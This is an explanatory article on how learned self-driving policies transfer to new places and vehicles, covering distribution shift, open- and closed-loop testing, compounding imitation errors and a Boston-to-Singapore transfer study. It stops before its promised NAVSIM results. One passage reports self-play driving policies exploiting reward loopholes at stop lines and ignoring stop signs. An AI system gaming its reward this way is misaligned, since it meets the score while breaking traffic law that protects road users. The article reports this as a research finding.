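# Learned driving policies in new situations and new vehicles: what transfers, what copying saves, and where it fails

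## What a driving policy learns, and what it means to copy it

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving system that maps what the vehicle senses to what it does next. Its inputs are camera images, often with readings from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its output is a planned path for the next few seconds, or the steering, throttle and brake commands themselves. Engineers used to write most of this mapping by hand, but increasingly they train a neural network to do it. A training program adjusts the network using many hours of recorded or simulated driving until its outputs suit the situations in the data. The training distribution is the set of those situations and how often each occurs.

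No training set contains every road, so a learned policy is useful only as far as it generalises, meaning that it behaves acceptably in situations that were not in its training data. The policy is a computer file, so a company can copy it into thousands of cars without retraining it, and each copy has the same skill and the same weaknesses.

### Three ways to get a policy

In *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a set of slides from the robotaxi company Waymo, Vanhoucke breaks driving into four questions: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? Engineers can answer the last question by writing rules, as in the Predictive Driver Model, a planner that won a research competition in 2023. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) explains that it predicts every other road user will keep its present speed and direction for four seconds, generates 15 candidate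 plans with different target speeds, scores each for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and carries out the best. An engineer can trace why such a planner braked. But the Predictive Driver Model was not designed to change lanes, and it tends to drive too cautiously as a result. Hand-written logic in general copes poorly with complex or unfamiliar scenes, according to *TrafficSignBench* (2026), whereas learned policies have a different weakness, which is that their training objective does not explicitly include traffic law.

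Imitation replaces the rules with examples. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form, the data are pairs of an observation *o* and the action *a* that the recorded driver took. Training adjusts the network π to minimise the sum of −log π(*a* | *o*) over all pairs, which is small when the network gives a high probability to what the driver did. The driver can also be a program. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on about 35 hours of simulated driving by a rule-based program on the streets of Parma, Italy. The training data were 62% urban streets and 38% roundabouts, with a mean speed of about 23 km/h. Most of the driving was straight with gentle acceleration, and hard braking and sharp steering were much rarer.

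Reinforcement learning does not require a driver to copy. The policy acts by trial and error in a simulator, a program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a simple reward of +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Every car in the simulator ran the same policy, which is called self-play, and together the cars accumulated about 63 years of driving.

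A reward that simple doesn't rule out reaching the destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, and a policy can settle on conventions that work among copies of itself but fail among people. When Cornelisse and colleagues added 30 minutes of recorded human driving as an anchor, at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic fell from 2.1% of test drives to 0.7%. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that other self-play policies, which their developers hope to run in Tartu, Estonia, exploited loopholes in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. The simulator also limits what a policy can learn. The one in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) draws road users as boxes and lanes as lines, so no policy can learn about debris or bad weather from it.

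Most deployed systems mix the three methods, as far as their makers disclose. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company at first relied heavily on recordings of manual driving and now also trains its policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. A separate layer of software checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

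### Modular and end-to-end design

A modular system has a separate component for each of Vanhoucke's four questions and passes readable information between them, such as a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Engineers can test each component on its own, but later components can't use anything the engineers left out of the list. An end-to-end model is one network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path or controls.

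Waymo has published an architecture that lies between the two. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another interprets unusual scenes more slowly, using a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) trained using Google's Gemini. It can prompt the system to take another route when, for example, a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane. These two components feed a third, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. The components exchange readable objects as well as learned strings of numbers, and during training the error signal runs back through all three. These models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour (distillation) and installs those.

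The label "end-to-end" causes some confusion. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that it describes how a network is trained, not how it is laid out, so a network with modules can qualify. The article suggests that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve may differ less than any of them admits. Waymo maintains that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet its safety standard. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour its own head start, and treats the question as open.

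### Five kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a policy meets in use and those it was trained on. Let *x* be what the vehicle senses and *y* the right response. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes, so some inputs become more common and others less. In a concept shift, *p*(*x*) stays the same but *p*(*y* | *x*), the right response to a given input, changes. Driving produces both kinds in at least five ways.

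The scene may look different, as when a policy trained on daytime images drives at night. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, changed one condition at a time in a photorealistic simulator. Performance fell by about 31% when the roads changed from rural to urban, by about the same amount when day changed to night, and by about 7% in moderate rain. How much such a change affects a policy depends on its input. Ceresini and colleagues tested their Parma policy on multi-lane highways, which were not in its training data, and report that it kept stable control. They attribute part of this result to the policy's input, an overhead drawing of lanes and vehicles. The drawing had no sensor noise and hid nothing from view, so the task was easier than driving from camera images.

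Rules or customs may differ between places. Most of the United States allows drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City prohibits it unless a sign permits the turn. The junction looks the same but the correct action is different, so better vision would not help.

One of Vanhoucke's examples of a rare event is a barbecue grill falling off a truck, which a training set may contain once or never. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) attributes distribution shift in driving largely to such gaps, since no data set covers every unusual scenario that could occur.

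A policy's own errors may put the car in a new situation. If the car drifts towards the kerb in a bend, it reaches a position that is rare in recordings of careful driving, and small errors can then grow. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such errors by rotating the car 4 degrees at the junction entry, using turns that the policy could otherwise complete in simulation. Each of the three policies they tested was weaker on one side, and rotating the car towards that side made between a fifth and a third of those turns fail.

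Finally, the vehicle may have changed. A heavier van needs more distance to stop on the same brake command, and a camera mounted higher gives a different view of the same road. The controller, the program that turns a planned path into vehicle motion, also matters. When Gao and colleagues replaced the controller, one policy completed half as many turns on one of their simulators.

Real moves tend to combine these changes. Zero-shot transfer, which means using a policy in a new place or vehicle without further training on data from it, may bring new scenery, rules and hardware all at once. In Mallak and Maalouf's simulations, the effects of several changes did not simply add up. After three simultaneous changes, every policy trained without a large pretrained vision model succeeded less than half the time, while those that used one succeeded more than 85% of the time.

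### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives the policy moments from a recorded drive and scores the plan it produces for each one. Older tests scored only how closely the plan matched what the human driver did. The plan never changes what happens next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic doesn't react to anything you do. In a closed-loop test, which runs in a simulator or on a road, the policy's actions affect what it encounters next.

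Researchers like open-loop tests because they are quick and repeatable. But every frame comes from the human's drive or close to it, so the tests leave out the situations that a policy's own mistakes would create. A good score also doesn't prove that the policy has understood the scene. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a small network matched the best open-loop results on a standard data set while receiving only the car's own speed and acceleration. This was possible because continuing the car's current motion is usually close to what the driver did.

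Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same planners in opposite orders. *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving* (2024) reports that a learned planner called Urban Driver scored 82 out of 100 in open loop and 50 in closed loop with reacting traffic. A simple rule-based planner that follows its lane and keeps a safe gap scored 38 and 77. Part of the rule-based planner's closed-loop lead may be an artefact, because the simulated traffic followed a similar gap-keeping model. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) notes this caveat about its own results on the same benchmark.

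Newer open-loop scores also check each plan for collisions and for leaving the road, and they predict closed-loop driving better. Across eight methods, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between closed-loop driving and one such score, from the NAVSIM benchmark. Across seven methods, they found no significant relation between closed-loop driving and plain distance from the recorded path. Eight methods is a small sample, and a score can rank policies roughly correctly while overstating how well all of them drive. Gao and colleagues examined ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, four leading models planned 86–95% of turns successfully under a strict rule. When those four and two others drove the turns themselves in three simulators, under a more lenient rule, they completed 36% on average, and the best result of any model on any simulator was 68%. Replays of the human drives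 passed 88–100%.

### Weights, copies and updates

A network's weights store what it has learned. They are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the network turns an input into an output. The self-play policy of Cornelisse and colleagues has about 650,000 weights. At four bytes each, they fit in a 2.6-megabyte file, which is smaller than many photographs. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor, but a second car needs only a copy of the file. If both cars run the same hardware and software, they will compute essentially the same output from the same input, including any mistakes.

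All vehicles that run the same driving software form a fleet. A company can change the whole fleet with an over-the-air update, which delivers new software wirelessly, without a workshop visit. The new version may not drive better, and whether it appears to can depend on the test. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), two open-loop checks each approved 6 of 12 updated versions of a learned planner. Every approved version scored lower in closed loop than the version it started from, although only three of the drops were clear enough to rule out chance.

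The company also controls where its copies drive. A system's operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and places in which it may drive itself. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. Level 4 cars need no human driver but operate only within restricted areas or conditions, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. A company can therefore respond to a fault by keeping its cars away from the situation that triggers it, without any retraining.

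A software recall is a formal safety-defect filing whose remedy is new software or a narrower operating domain. The cars usually don't have to be returned, and the company may file after it has made the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo had updated its software on 17 November 2025, weeks before it filed the recall.

### What outsiders can know about a failure

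Public records of a road incident mostly describe what the car did. They show that the system failed to transfer to the situation it met, but outsiders often cannot tell whether the cause was a learned component, a hand-written rule, the map or a person.

Driverless cars can call on remote assistance, people who answer queries from the vehicle without steering it, and their part in a car's behavior is easy to overlook. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car's software sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. A bystander would have seen a self-driving car break the law, with no sign that a person had answered a query first. Even with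 the exchange on record, it is arguable whether the fault lay with the agent alone or also with a system that needed human help and acted on the answer while the stop arms were still out.

Regulators often start with no more information than a bystander has. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle defects in the United States, opened its inquiry into Waymo cars and school buses in October 2025 based on a media report about one car in Atlanta. Fuller answers take longer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the National Transportation Safety Board's final report to take 12 to 24 months, and a company may replace the software under investigation more than once in that time.

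## Steering learned from human examples: how small errors grow

A policy that copies careful drivers may never learn to recover from its own small errors, because the recordings it learns from rarely show a recovery. Pomerleau (1989) warned of this problem in *ALVINN*, a report on a neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Teaching a network to recover

Pomerleau first trained ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes instead of examples from a human driver. Each scene was labelled with the turn that would bring the van back to the centre of the road. The drawing program varied the van's position, so the scenes included off-centre views. The network steered the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. But the scenes took about six hours of computing to draw, and the network steered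 unreliably on curves sharper than those in the drawings.

Pomerleau then let the network learn from a person at the wheel, which took less than five minutes according to *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990). This created the gap he had warned about, because the person kept to the middle of the road and the camera never recorded a view from which the van had to recover. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how he made such views artificially. A program shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, to imitate the view from up to 1.75 metres off course. It moved the nearby road further than the distant road to keep the perspective right, and it corrected the steering label for the displacement.

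Long straight stretches could also make the network lose its ability to take curves. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a store of 200 road scenes and replaced 15 of them after each new camera image, starting with the ten on which the network made the smallest errors. The trained network, which had only about 5,000 connections, drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. It also handled parts of the road it had not been trained on.

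The chip maker NVIDIA returned to the idea with a larger network, later named PilotNet. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) reports that the team collected about 72 hours of driving with three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras recorded off-centre views, and software generated further shifts and rotations from them. The label for each altered image was the steering that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds. On the road, the network used only the centre camera. On a typical local drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the researchers assumed in simulation, that would be one takeover every five minutes.

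Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, recall that an early network, trained with shifted but not rotated views, steered a mobile robot along a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The team suspected that the network could recover from a wrong position but not from a wrong direction. After they added rotated views, the robot stayed on the path.

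Altered images also have flaws that real ones lack. NVIDIA's software treated the world as flat, so poles and trees came out distorted, and the distortion revealed how far the software had moved the view. In 2019, PilotNet's simulator scores kept rising while its driving on real roads became less stable. These closed-loop tests misled the team because the simulator altered its images by the same method as the training set, and the network was using the distortions to find its path.

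To measure the effect, the team recorded the same highway twice, once with the driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right edge. A network that used the distortions would drift towards the human driver's side in simulation. On a scale where 100% means full agreement with the driver's offset, networks trained on human paths often scored above 50%. The team then replaced the human path in the training labels with hand-marked lane centres, which brought the scores below 5%.

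By 2020 the best version of PilotNet averaged about 500 kilometres of highway between takeovers, using one camera and no map. But examples of recovery do not protect a policy against every other change in conditions. Before a demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the team tuned the network with recordings made on the course during a rainy spell. It drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane after workers changed the fences and banners around the track. The team had to retrain it on site.

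### Why the cost can grow as T²ε

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly such drift can affect a cloned policy. Suppose a drive consists of *T* decisions, each with a cost from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible). Let *J*(π) be the expected total cost when the policy π drives, and *J*(π\*) the expected total cost when the expert drives. Let ε be the policy's error rate, which is how often it chooses a different action from the expert in the situations the expert meets, averaged over the *T* steps.

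The argument is simplest for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the policy makes its first mistake, it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation from the expert's own drives. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is therefore at most ε*ₜ*, the error rate at that step. After the mistake the car may be somewhere the expert never went. The error rate gives no information about the policy's behaviour there, so the worst case is a cost of 1 at each of the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

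*J*(π) − *J*(π\*) ≤ Σ ε*ₜ* (*T* − *t* + 1) ≤ *T* Σ ε*ₜ* = *T*²ε.

One factor of *T* comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from how long its consequences can last.

A 100-second drive at ten decisions a second has *T* = 1,000 decisions. Suppose the policy errs once in 10,000 decisions, so ε = 0.0001. Then at most about one drive in ten contains a mistake, since *T*ε = 0.1. If each of those drives goes wrong at the first step and stays wrong for all 1,000, the average is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 wrong steps per drive, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affects only the step on which it happens.

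The figure of 100 assumes that the mistakes come at the very start. With the same error rate at every step, the sum above comes to about 50. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a worked example in which mistakes do grow quadratically. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it must rely on its own previous prediction. The paper's formula gives about 47 expected mistakes for these values of *T* and ε.

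The bound is an upper limit on total cost, and any disagreement with the expert can count as a cost, so it doesn't predict 100 crashes or 100 dangerous moments. Many policies with the same ε will do far better, because a car ten centimetres off centre can usually recover. Ordinary recordings also contain some small corrections. Bojarski and colleagues found that their human drivers typically strayed from the lane centre with a standard deviation of about 20 centimetres. The total can never exceed *T*, because the cost of each step is at most 1. With ε = 0.0001, *T*²ε reaches *T* after 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, and from then on the bound rules nothing out.

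### DAgger: labels for the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert drives first, and a policy learns from the recording. Then the policy drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. A new policy learns from the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. If the policy tends to drift left, the data soon includes many views from too far left, each labeled with the expert's correction.

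DAgger's guarantee depends on how much harm one wrong action does. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy drives the first part of a trip and the expert drives the rest, moving the handover one step later adds at most *u* times the policy's error rate at that step. Moving it from the start of the trip to the end therefore adds at most *uT*ε. DAgger's bound is *uT*ε plus a term that does not grow with *T*.

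With *u* = 1, the main term for the example above is 0.1. If the expert needed three seconds to recover and incurred the full cost at every step during that time, *u* would be 30 and the term would be 3. If even the expert could not recover, *u* could be as large as *T*, which would bring the bound back to 100.

The figures 100 and 0.1 are therefore not fully comparable. The 0.1 leaves out the constant, which could be larger than the term itself. In DAgger's bound, ε also measures different errors, those made in situations that the learning policies reach, which may be harder to get right than the expert's own. The proof requires a strongly convex training loss, roughly one with a single bowl-shaped minimum, and a number of training rounds that grows about in proportion to *T*. Neural networks generally do not have strongly convex losses, so for them the result gives reason to expect improvement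 but does not guarantee it.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A simple controller learned to steer from a person's example. When it trained only on recordings of the person driving, more laps didn't improve it, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. A player trained only on the program's runs often got stuck against obstacles, because it had no examples of what to do up close. Iterative methods such as DAgger collected those examples, and players trained with them learned to get free.

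Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that DAgger needs an expert available during training, which can be expensive or impractical. For a car, it also means letting an imperfect policy make mistakes, at least in simulation or with a safety driver ready. ALVINN and PilotNet avoid both problems by training on shifted images whose corrected labels come from a formula, but these images cover only the errors an engineer thought to generate.

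### When the growth is linear, quadratic or worse

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no method can avoid quadratic growth in every task, even when the expert is deterministic and the learner can question it during training. The proof uses tasks constructed to force errors to compound. DAgger has no advantage over cloning in such tasks, so its benefit in driving depends on how often a car can recover from a mistake.

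Later work has shown that cloning itself can do better than the 2010 bound suggests. With *n* recorded drives of *T* steps, the standard analysis gives an extra error proportional to *T*²/*n*. Foster and colleagues reduced this to *T*/*n* for a deterministic expert that the policy can represent exactly. Their result requires one policy for all time steps, trained with the logarithmic loss, −log π(*a* | *o*), which behaviour cloning commonly minimises. They bound the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in the drive, rather than counting errors step by step. This bound depends on the number of recorded drives and the range of candidate policies, but not on the length of a drive. A departure may still spoil all *T* steps, so the bound on the total extra error grows in proportion to *T*.

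Quadratic growth is still possible if the learner uses a separate policy for every time step, because what it learns at one step then cannot help at the next. It is also possible if the expert acts partly at random, unless mistakes are easy enough to recover from. This second condition may be closer to real recordings, because human drivers do not respond identically each time they meet the same scene. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the gap to the expert did not grow on longer tasks once they had put the scores on a common scale. They still expect instability in practice and consider many of the theory's assumptions too coarse to explain it.

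Steering adds a difficulty that these results mostly leave out. A board game player can match an expert's move exactly, but a network that outputs a steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors in this setting can grow exponentially with *T*, even in a stable system, where the effect of any outside disturbance dies away by itself.

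The proof uses two systems that look the same in the expert's demonstrations but need different corrections, and the learner doesn't know which one it is controlling. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well on the demonstrations will destabilise one of the two systems, where small errors then multiply. In an experiment on such a system, plain cloning went so far off course that applying no control eventually did better. However, that system was a mathematical example designed to be hard, and the theorem does not establish that cars on ordinary roads behave the same way.

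Simchowitz and colleagues also found that simple cloning works without severe compounding of errors if the expert's demonstrations stabilise the system and cover a sufficiently spread-out range of states. This gives some theoretical support to the long practice of adding off-centre views, although the theorem concerns the expert's own drives, not altered images. Two techniques common in robotics also helped in the experiment. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, drifted less than plain cloning. Committing to four or eight actions at a time, called action chunking, reduced the drift further. If the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid errors growing exponentially in the worst case.

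### Perturbed paths in larger systems

Training still needed artificial mistakes, even with more data and better networks. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a Waymo planner on about 30 million examples of recorded driving and found that plain imitation was not good enough. To create examples of recovery, they moved the car off its recorded path at one point and fitted a smooth path back to it. Some altered paths led to collisions or went off the road, so the training objective also penalised collisions and leaving the road. The planner's input was an overhead drawing of the scene, which a program can redraw from the new position without the distortions that had caused errors in PilotNet.

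Newer end-to-end planners still show the same weakness in closed-loop tests. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them in photorealistic simulations rebuilt from real recordings. When the planners only had to predict the recorded path, they did almost as well on simulated images as on real ones, which suggests that image quality was not the main problem. Once they controlled the car, however, they completed on average only 39%, 50% and 65% of their routes before the test ended, for example because they crashed or left the road.

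Lin and colleagues then rotated, stretched and added noise to the planners' paths, and simulated what would happen on each altered path. They used these simulated drives to train one network to adjust a planner's output and another to estimate the long-term result of each candidate path. With these additions, all three planners covered more than 93% of their routes.

But the gains were uneven. The first planner's collision score rose from 57 to 76 out of 100, where higher is better, while the third planner's stayed at about 71. These results come from 70 scenes in which the other road users followed recorded movements. The new system both learned from altered paths and chose among several plans, so the main comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the altered paths alone.

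### Causal confusion: copying the wrong cue

A cloned policy can also fail without drifting. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) defines causal confusion as brittle or unsafe behaviour that results from spurious correlations in the demonstrations. The policy predicts the driver's action from something that accompanies the action without causing it.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Suppose the camera's view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who is braking will probably still be braking a moment later. The network can reach a low training error by relying on the light and largely ignoring the pedestrian ahead. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so the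 policy has no cue to start braking. A second network that cannot see the dashboard drives better, despite having less information, because it has to learn from the road.

More recordings of the same kind would not fix this, since the light would predict braking in those too. De Haan and colleagues proposed finding the real cause by intervention, either by letting the policy act and observing the result or by asking the expert about selected situations. This is another reason to collect data while the learner drives.

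A car's own speed can mislead a policy in a similar way. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues studied this in the CARLA driving simulator in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). At ten images a second, a 30-second wait at a red light produces about 300 examples of staying still but only a few of moving off. A policy can learn from these that a stopped car should stay stopped, and may then fail to start again when the light turns green. This failure is hard to see in an open-loop test, because "stay stopped" is almost always the right answer for a stationary car.

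More recent tests by Lin and colleagues suggest that such a shortcut helps little. One of their comparison networks received no camera images, only information such as the car's speed, acceleration and past path. It covered an average of 13% of each route, even though its training data included the simulated deviations. A related network had matched the best open-loop results in the experiment that Wang and colleagues cite.

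Codevilla and colleagues also found large differences between training runs. Networks with the same design and data could drive noticeably better or worse depending on their random starting weights and the order of the examples. A single good result may therefore be partly luck, so a published comparison based on one run of each method is weak evidence that one method is better. A company can still test several trained versions and install the best one.

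### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning deals with compounding errors directly, because the policy trains in the situations that its own actions create. If it drifts towards the kerb in simulation, it can learn from the consequences to steer back, without an expert to label the correction. It can also, in principle, become better than the drivers in the recordings.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo combined this with imitation. They trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving, using both the recorded actions and a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They then sorted their test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenes, which the recordings covered thoroughly, but the combined method had over 38% fewer failures in the hardest ones. Imitation kept the policy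 close to human driving habits, which a simple reward does not describe, and the reward added information about outcomes that were rare in the recordings.

The choice of reward remains a weak point. Huang and colleagues note that with a reward based only on collisions, the policy must crash to learn that a situation was dangerous, so such training is restricted to simulation. Distance is a poor substitute because a pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping into the road may be equally far away. Huang and colleagues' system uses vision-language models to rate how risky a scene looks during training, but not once the policy is deployed. In CARLA, the average severity of collisions was 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest earlier method that used such models. These results depend on the quality of the risk ratings that supply the reward, and the tests did not include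 a real car.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy without human recordings, using self-play over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. They varied the reward between copies of the policy so that it met both cautious and aggressive traffic. The policy outperformed the best earlier systems on three public benchmarks, some with recorded human traffic, without having trained on any of them. In long simulated runs, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

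This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to recover from its own mistakes without a human example. It partly conflicts with Cornelisse and colleagues' finding that their self-play policy had fewer at-fault collisions with human traffic after they added half an hour of recorded driving. The two projects used different simulators and rewards, so it is still unclear how much human data self-play needs.

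The Apple team tested its policy only in simulation. The simulator gave the policy a compact description of the lanes and nearby road users instead of raw sensor data. In a real car, a perception system would have to produce that description from cameras, lidar and radar. It might miss a pedestrian or misplace a lane, and 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play would have given the policy little practice with such errors.

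## Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore

Most driving benchmarks mix recordings from several cities and use the mixture for both training and testing, so a planner that relies on the habits and scenery of one city can still score well. Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) looked for this weakness in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* by training planners on one city and testing them in another without adaptation.

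### One planner, two cities

Their main experiment used nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second drives in Boston and Singapore. The training data was 2.1 hours for Boston and 1.7 hours for Singapore, far less than the 72 hours used to train NVIDIA's 2016 network. They tested on another 77 drives in Boston and 73 in Singapore.

The planner, LAW, is an end-to-end model that plans a path from camera images. Naeinian and colleagues kept its design and training procedure fixed and changed only the image encoder, the first part of the network, which turns each image into numbers for the rest to use. LAW's standard encoder, a Swin Transformer, was first trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs with objects labelled by people. The alternatives were first trained by self-supervision, which needs no labels. I-JEPA predicts a summary of the hidden parts of an image from the visible parts,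 MAE fills in missing pixels, and DINOv2 learns to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture.

Path error is the distance between the planned position and the human driver's actual position, averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead. The collision rate is the share of plans that would have hit something in the recording. Naeinian and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the error in the new city by the error in the training city. A ratio of 1 means the error was the same in both cities.

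With the standard encoder, the planner trained on Boston had a mean path error of 0.60 m in Boston and 5.86 m in Singapore, a ratio of 9.77. Its collision rate rose from 0.32% to 6.19%, a ratio of 19.34, though the abstract gives 19.43. The loss was small in the other direction. A planner trained on Singapore had an error of 0.87 m there and 1.11 m in Boston, a ratio of 1.28. A planner trained on both cities had an error of 0.69 m over both.

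These are open-loop results, so the 6.19% does not show how often the planner would crash if it drove.

### What the ratio leaves out

The error ratio compares scores from two different cities, so it partly measures which city is harder. Singapore seems to be harder, since even the planner trained there had a larger error there than the Boston planner had in Boston. It is fairer to compare both planners in the same city. In Singapore, the Boston planner's error was 6.7 times that of the Singapore planner (5.86 m against 0.87 m). In Boston, the Singapore planner's error was 1.9 times that of the Boston planner (1.11 m against 0.60 m). The move from Boston still looks worse, but the difference between the two directions is about half as large as the original ratios suggest.

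The home error may also be too low. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) reports that end-to-end planners get inflated scores when their training and test drives cover the same places. Its main comparison tests two versions of a planner on 7,941 samples that neither trained on, though one version may have seen the same places in other drives and the other has not. Naeinian and colleagues kept the two cities apart, but their numbers of drives match the standard nuScenes split, which allows the same street to appear in both training and test drives. If the Boston planner's home test included streets from its training drives, that would lower its home error and raise the ratio.

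Another planner's error rose much less between the same two cities. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained SparseDrive on the Boston part of nuScenes. Its path error was 0.61 m in Boston, almost the same as LAW's, and 1.06 to 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore, or about 1.7 to 2.2 times as high. LAW's almost tenfold rise is therefore a result for one planner with one encoder, and a poor guide to how much error usually rises from Boston to Singapore.

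### Is left-hand traffic the cause?

Cars drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. In the Boston recordings, oncoming cars pass on the left, and a left turn crosses their path. Both are reversed in Singapore, so a planner may recognise the road and still choose the wrong side. Naeinian and colleagues consider this mismatch a likely reason for the poor transfer.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a different policy, trained on Singapore and tested in a simulation of Boston. One car drifted left into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. The example shows that the fault occurs, but not how often.

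Driving side cannot easily explain the whole pattern in Naeinian and colleagues' results. Switching from right to left is as large a change as switching from left to right, yet the standard encoder lost far more from Boston to Singapore than from Singapore to Boston. A large I-JEPA encoder whose weights could still change during training showed the opposite order, with a ratio of about 6 from Boston to Singapore and almost 8 from Singapore to Boston.

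With the standard encoder, the Boston planner's path in Singapore was already 3.55 m off after one second, which is also odd. A real car can hardly move that far sideways in a second, so unless the plans were physically impossible, much of the error was probably along the road, in the planned speed. Weather, light and season may also have differed between the two sets of recordings, and Naeinian and colleagues did not separate these effects.

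Mirroring the Singapore images and paths, so that traffic appears on the right, could isolate the effect of driving side. If the Boston planner's error then fell to near its level in Boston, driving side would be the main cause of the higher error in Singapore. Mirroring makes signs unreadable, so the planner would also need to be tested on mirrored Boston images to measure how much harm mirroring does by itself. Testing the same planner in several right-hand cities that differ from Boston in other ways would also help. Each condition would need several training runs, whereas Naeinian and colleagues ran each of theirs only once.

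### Four cities on NAVSIM

Naeinian and colleagues also used the NAVSIM benchmark, which adds Las Vegas and Pittsburgh and scores each plan out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort. The planner makes only one plan per scene, so the test is open-loop, although they describe it as closed-loop.

The scores below are for TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and lidar, with an ordinary supervised encoder.

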